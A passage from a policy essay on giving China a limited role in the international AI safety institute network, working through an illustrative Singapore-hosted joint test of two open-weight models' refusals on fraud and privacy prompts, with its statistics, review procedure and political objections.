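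China's quick admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, shows that Washington's doubts did not extend to every technology. Lucas points out in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that China's entry meant all five recognised nuclear-weapon states could coordinate their controls with the other members.

The network today looks more like the MTCR than FATF. It is an informal group dealing with sensitive technology, and the United States distrusts Chinese conduct in the field, so a Chinese application for membership could be pending for a very long time. But the MTCR also shows that a country can follow a group's rules from outside. China has agreed to apply the regime's guidelines, and the members formally recognise four other countries as "unilateral adherents". A Chinese regulator could similarly announce that it would use the network's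 testing guidance. Washington's complaints about missile exports show the problem with relying on a promise alone. Outsiders also need to see whether China is keeping it, and a joint testing exercise would let them check this for AI.

### A worked example

The following exercise is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. It has a precedent among close allies. When the British and American institutes agreed to cooperate in 2024, they planned to start with "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

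Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory joins the Singaporean and Australian institutes for a six-month testing project. Singapore hosts it, Australia takes part because it did the Mandarin testing in earlier exercises, and Britain sends the invitation as the network's coordinator. The teams test whether two open-weight models refuse requests in English and Mandarin to help with fraud and invasions of privacy. They leave out hacking, weapons and new ways of defeating safeguards, where shared knowledge could do far more harm. Before starting, the organisers check every Chinese participant against the US Entity List.

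Singapore chooses one American and one Chinese model, using criteria it has published beforehand. If each country chose its own model, it could pick one it knew would do well. Developers must have released the weights at least three months earlier, every team must be able to run the models on its own computers, and the two models should be similar in size and age. The developers hear about the exercise but do not see the questions.

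The teams use 400 questions in each language. They take 300 from public datasets and write the other 100 themselves, half in Shanghai and half in Australia. They then translate and check each other's work. The Chinese writers might include scams common in China that a foreign tester would not think of. Either team can reject a question, but Singapore publishes the number of rejections and their subjects. Shanghai would presumably reject anything about Chinese politics, so the exercise would not measure censorship.

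The number of questions affects what the teams can conclude. If a model answers about 80% of 400 questions acceptably, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a two-point gap between the models could easily be chance. As a rough guide, the teams should look for a gap of at least five or six points before calling one model safer than the other.

Each team runs the models on its own computers, so nobody needs to log into another team's system. The teams compare digital fingerprints of the downloaded files to make sure their copies are identical. They start with 50 trial questions and exchange logs, since the network's pilot exercise showed how much small differences in settings can change a score. Once their trial results are close, they fix the settings and run the full test. Each team puts 400 questions to two models in two languages, which produces 1,600 answers.

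A Chinese and an Australian reviewer then judge Singapore's 1,600 answers separately, without knowing which model wrote them. The other two sets serve as a check on the runs. For one model in one language, the reviewers' judgements might look like this:

| Judgement | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers accept the answer | 300 | 75% |
| Only the Chinese reviewer accepts it | 20 | 5% |
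| Only the Australian reviewer accepts it | 20 | 5% |
| Both reject it | 60 | 15% |

Each reviewer accepted 320 answers, or 80%. If the teams published only that figure, the reviewers would seem to agree completely, although they disagreed about 40 answers. The teams should therefore publish a range, from 75% if an answer needs both reviewers' approval to 85% if it needs only one.

Their 90% agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds. Two reviewers who each accepted 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time, because most answers would pass both. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here kappa is (90 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

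A third reviewer, from Singapore, sorts the 40 disputed answers by cause: poor translation, different national laws, misreading or a difference in judgement. The reviewer does not overrule anyone. The final report gives both views, with examples. Either team can add a comment but cannot remove a result. The teams agree on this rule and the publication date before they run the first test. If they find something dangerous, they tell the developer first and delay publishing the details for 30 days.

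The project ends when the report comes out. It stops earlier in any of these cases:

- a team passes unpublished questions to a developer;
- a government orders its team to withhold a result;
- the teams still cannot reproduce each other's trial scores after two attempts;
- a team withdraws, in which case Singapore publishes the results completed by then.

If the teams wanted to add hacking tests or unreleased models, they would need a new agreement.

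The exercise could also provide a modest test of confidentiality. Suppose the teams keep their 100 new questions secret for a year, then give them to the next versions of both models along with 100 fresh questions of similar difficulty. If a model did much better on the old questions, it might have been trained on them. With 100 of each and scores around 80%, the gap would have to be about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The test would not show who had leaked the questions, and it might not catch a developer who had used them discreetly.

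### Singapore as host

Singapore is the obvious host for such a project. It ran most of the network's multilingual and agent exercises, has staff who speak both languages, and has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming. It is also considering an invitation to join WAICO, so its officials have reason to stay on good terms with both sides.

Singapore is not fully neutral, however, because it is a founding member of the network and works closely with the American and British institutes. If CAISI objected strongly, Singapore would have to weigh one Chinese project against a much more valuable relationship. Beijing might also wonder whether a network member would report an embarrassing result for an American model as prominently as one for a Chinese model. Setting the publication rules beforehand would address much of that concern.

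A university or a non-profit tester could take over as host if governments found the arrangement too difficult. Participants in a discussion of the summer's AI summits generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026). An independent host would make the arrangement politically easier for everyone, but Chinese regulators would probably give its results less weight.

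### Objections to a partial role

Such a project would not give anyone access to unreleased models or early warning of an accident, and 1,600 answers about fraud and privacy would not make AI much safer. Some supporters of Chinese membership would therefore say it is too small to matter. But it would provide evidence to replace a few of the guesses that both sides of the membership debate make about how a Chinese institution would behave. Members would learn whether it published an unflattering result about a Chinese model and followed agreed methods when they were inconvenient. They would learn less about whether to trust it with dangerous material, because a partner can easily behave well when little is at stake.

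Opponents are more likely to see a small project as the first step towards full access, but partial roles do not lead to membership on their own. Observer status at FATF did lead to membership, but FATF intended that from the start and said so. China has applied the MTCR's guidelines for years without being admitted, and its nominee's place on the International AI Safety Report's panel has not brought the government a seat in the network.

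The more realistic danger is gradual expansion. After one successful exercise, someone might suggest adding a few easy hacking tasks, then harder ones, until the Chinese team was seeing material that nobody would have offered at the start. A fixed end date helps because the members have to decide each time whether to continue. They should also publish the list of excluded subjects, so that legislators and companies can see any change. These measures cannot control everything that colleagues tell each other informally, which is a good reason to keep anyone who handles secret tests of unreleased models off the project.

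Beijing might also refuse a role that looked second-class. At Bletchley, Wu spoke of "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefits", according to the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*. In its October 2023 framework for AI governance, China opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI development. China is also in a much stronger position than when it joined FATF as an observer. It now has WAICO, and Tabassi and colleagues describe its ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance.

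China has accepted limited roles when they were useful. It attended FATF meetings as an observer for more than two years while openly seeking full membership, and it nominated an expert to a purely advisory panel. FATF offered a clear path to full membership, which the network does not. Without such a path, Beijing would probably turn down associate membership, especially if Kenya had a vote and China did not.

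A single project avoids much of this problem because it does not require a ranking. In the worked example, the Chinese team writes as many new questions as the Australian one, its reviewer's judgements count equally, and neither team can remove the other's findings. Chinese officials could present the project as cooperation between equals, and the network's members could truthfully say that they had not admitted China. The invitation would probably be easier to accept if Singapore sent it and described the Shanghai laboratory as a partner rather than an observer.
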